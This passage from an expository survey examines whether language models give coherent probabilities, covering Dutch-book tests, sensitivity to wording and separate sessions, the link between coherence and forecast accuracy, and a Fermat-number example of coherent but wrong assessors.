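That figure probably overstates the problem, however. Suppose a model misidentifies a book's author as Smith instead of Jones, and confidently answers "Leeds" to the whole question because Smith was born there. Once the researchers supply the right author, the model has to give Jones's birthplace, which it may not be able to do. Lower confidence is then coherent, because "the author was born in Leeds" doesn't imply anything about the model's guess for Jones. Sampling also adds noise. When the true level of agreement is one half, a share based on 16 answers has a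 standard error of 0.125.

### Equivalent wordings and separate conversations

Li and colleagues also compared the probabilities assigned to "the label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z", which mean the same thing when exactly one of the three labels applies. The two probabilities differed by 0.060 on average for Jev and 0.106 for Qwen3.8-27B.

These errors only partly resemble the human ones. As support theory predicts for people, Jev's separate probabilities for the three labels added up to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 texts, with an average total of 1.14, but Qwen's totals averaged 0.71. Both models gave the explicit "Y or Z" a lower probability than "not X", whereas people give a category a higher probability when they see it broken into parts.

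Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, offers an explanation for why a model's probabilities can depend on wording. In his example, a model learns from two authors who write equal amounts. One always asserts A and writes formally 60% of the time, while the other always denies A and writes formally 40% of the time. A perfect predictor assigns A a probability of 60% after a formal question and 40% after an informal one, because the style is evidence about who is writing. These probabilities are incoherent as opinions about A, since the style of a question has no bearing on whether A is true. He argues that more data or a larger model wouldn't remove the difference, because training only rewards predicting the text.

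Models respect the constraints much more often when they can see their earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested three models on forecasting questions, with ten scenarios each for nested events, different descriptions of one event, and sets of exclusive outcomes. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and scenario type. When they asked the questions in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

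The first figure warrants some caution, because a tiny random difference adds as much to a count of Dutch books as a large stable one. The improvement is still too large to ignore. But a model that has given the first statement a probability of 0.7 can satisfy the constraints by fitting its later answers to that number, even if 0.7 was a bad estimate.

### All the answers at once

Checking pairs isn't enough, so Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied the linear-program test to whole sets of answers in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, many of which imply others. For example, a return in the lowest range is also negative. They asked about each event in a fresh session.

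They used the measure Andrews had proposed, the guaranteed profit per dollar staked. If the profit is 0.002, the answers can be made coherent by changing each of them by at most 0.002. The average profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, which was nearly coherent, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, which was off by about 20 percentage points.

Andrews and Sarkar studied when GPT-OSS-120B gives incoherent probabilities. Asking about all 14 events together almost eliminated the incoherence. Irrelevant remarks could increase it tenfold, and the largest increases came when the user mentioned a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%" or said they felt optimistic. Randomness wasn't the main cause, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

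### Is coherence a sign of accuracy?

More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar ranked the 15 models by coherence and by Brier score, and the rank correlation was 0.91. Some models may have seen the stock returns in training, which could have improved their Brier scores. The range of Brier scores was also narrow, from 0.197 to 0.216, so large differences in coherence went with small differences in accuracy.

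Paleka and colleagues found weaker correlations for the two rules. The correlation between violations of Consequence and the Brier score was 0.51 on the market questions and 0.21 on the news questions. For Paraphrase, it was 0.57 and 0.13. Violations of a check on conditional probabilities correlated more strongly with the Brier score, at 0.92 and 0.71. The researchers attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate at forecasting.

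Potash compared questions within each model, which removes this difficulty. Larger gaps went with larger errors in all seven models, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this is arithmetic, since if two answers that should agree are 0.6 apart, at least one must be 0.3 or more from the truth. But the gap doesn't show which answer is wrong. When the gap was large, the direct answer was usually less accurate for Gemini, while the answer reconstructed from the parts was usually less accurate for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5.

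Paleka and colleagues tested whether forcing a model to be coherent improves its forecasts, as it should if coherence causes accuracy. They generated related questions and adjusted the model's answers until they were consistent with one another. The model became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. This is compatible with the theorem that the nearest coherent repair always lowers the total penalty, because the theorem covers the whole set of answers and they kept only the adjusted answer to the original question.

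Training for accuracy seems to work better than training for consistency alone. Andrews reports that when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions, it also violated fewer of the consistency rules, although the training didn't target them. Dragonevskiy trained small models against a trader that looked for Dutch books, and half of the runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term to the training fixed this.

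As we saw with repairs, coherent probabilities can be far from the truth, so an assessor can pass every test and still be wrong. For example, Pierre de Fermat believed that every number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime. This implies that 2³² + 1 is prime, but in 1732 Leonhard Euler found that 641 divides it. Here are two invented assessors from before Euler's discovery:

| Statement | First assessor | Second assessor | Truth |
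|---|---|---|---|
| Every number 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime | 0.95 | 0.06 | false |
| 2³² + 1 is prime | 0.97 | 0.04 | false |
| 2³² + 1 is not a product of two smaller whole numbers | 0.97 | 0.05 | false |

The first assessor obeys both rules, and would still pass if we repeated or reworded the questions. The second assessor violates monotonicity, because the first statement implies the second but gets a higher probability. It also gives different probabilities to the last two statements, which are equivalent. Yet the second assessor's total Brier penalty is 0.008 out of a possible 3, while the first's is 2.78.

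### From ordinary events to conjectures

The language-model studies above used future events, stock returns, short texts, factual questions and invented records, not unproved mathematical statements. The dice experiment does involve a mathematical implication, but it takes only a few seconds to see.

Potash's questions come closest to mathematics, because they have exact answers. When the invented scenarios stated every probability, models only had to calculate, and no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The gaps were larger when the records used words such as "usually" and the statement was a conjunction of several claims, reaching 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Judging an open conjecture is more like this harder task, because nobody supplies the numbers. A model that calculates well may therefore still give incoherent probabilities for conjectures.

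Implications between conjectures are also harder to notice. Someone who compares two review scores can see that one implies the other, but someone asked about P ≠ NP has to remember Ladner's theorem to see its connection with NP-intermediate problems. Experts often remember such results, and hardly anyone in Gasarch's poll contradicted the implication from the circuit claim to P ≠ NP. But yes-or-no answers can hide inconsistent probabilities, since someone who gives 90% to the circuit claim and 80% to P ≠ NP would answer yes to both.

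Goldbach's conjecture would make a better test. One could ask for the probability of the two-prime version in one session and of the three-prime version in another, repeating and rewording each question several times, and then ask in a third session whether the versions are equivalent and why. The proof takes only a few lines, so many people and most current models could probably give it. An assessor that proves the equivalence but consistently gives the versions different probabilities has the knowledge to be coherent but isn't using it.
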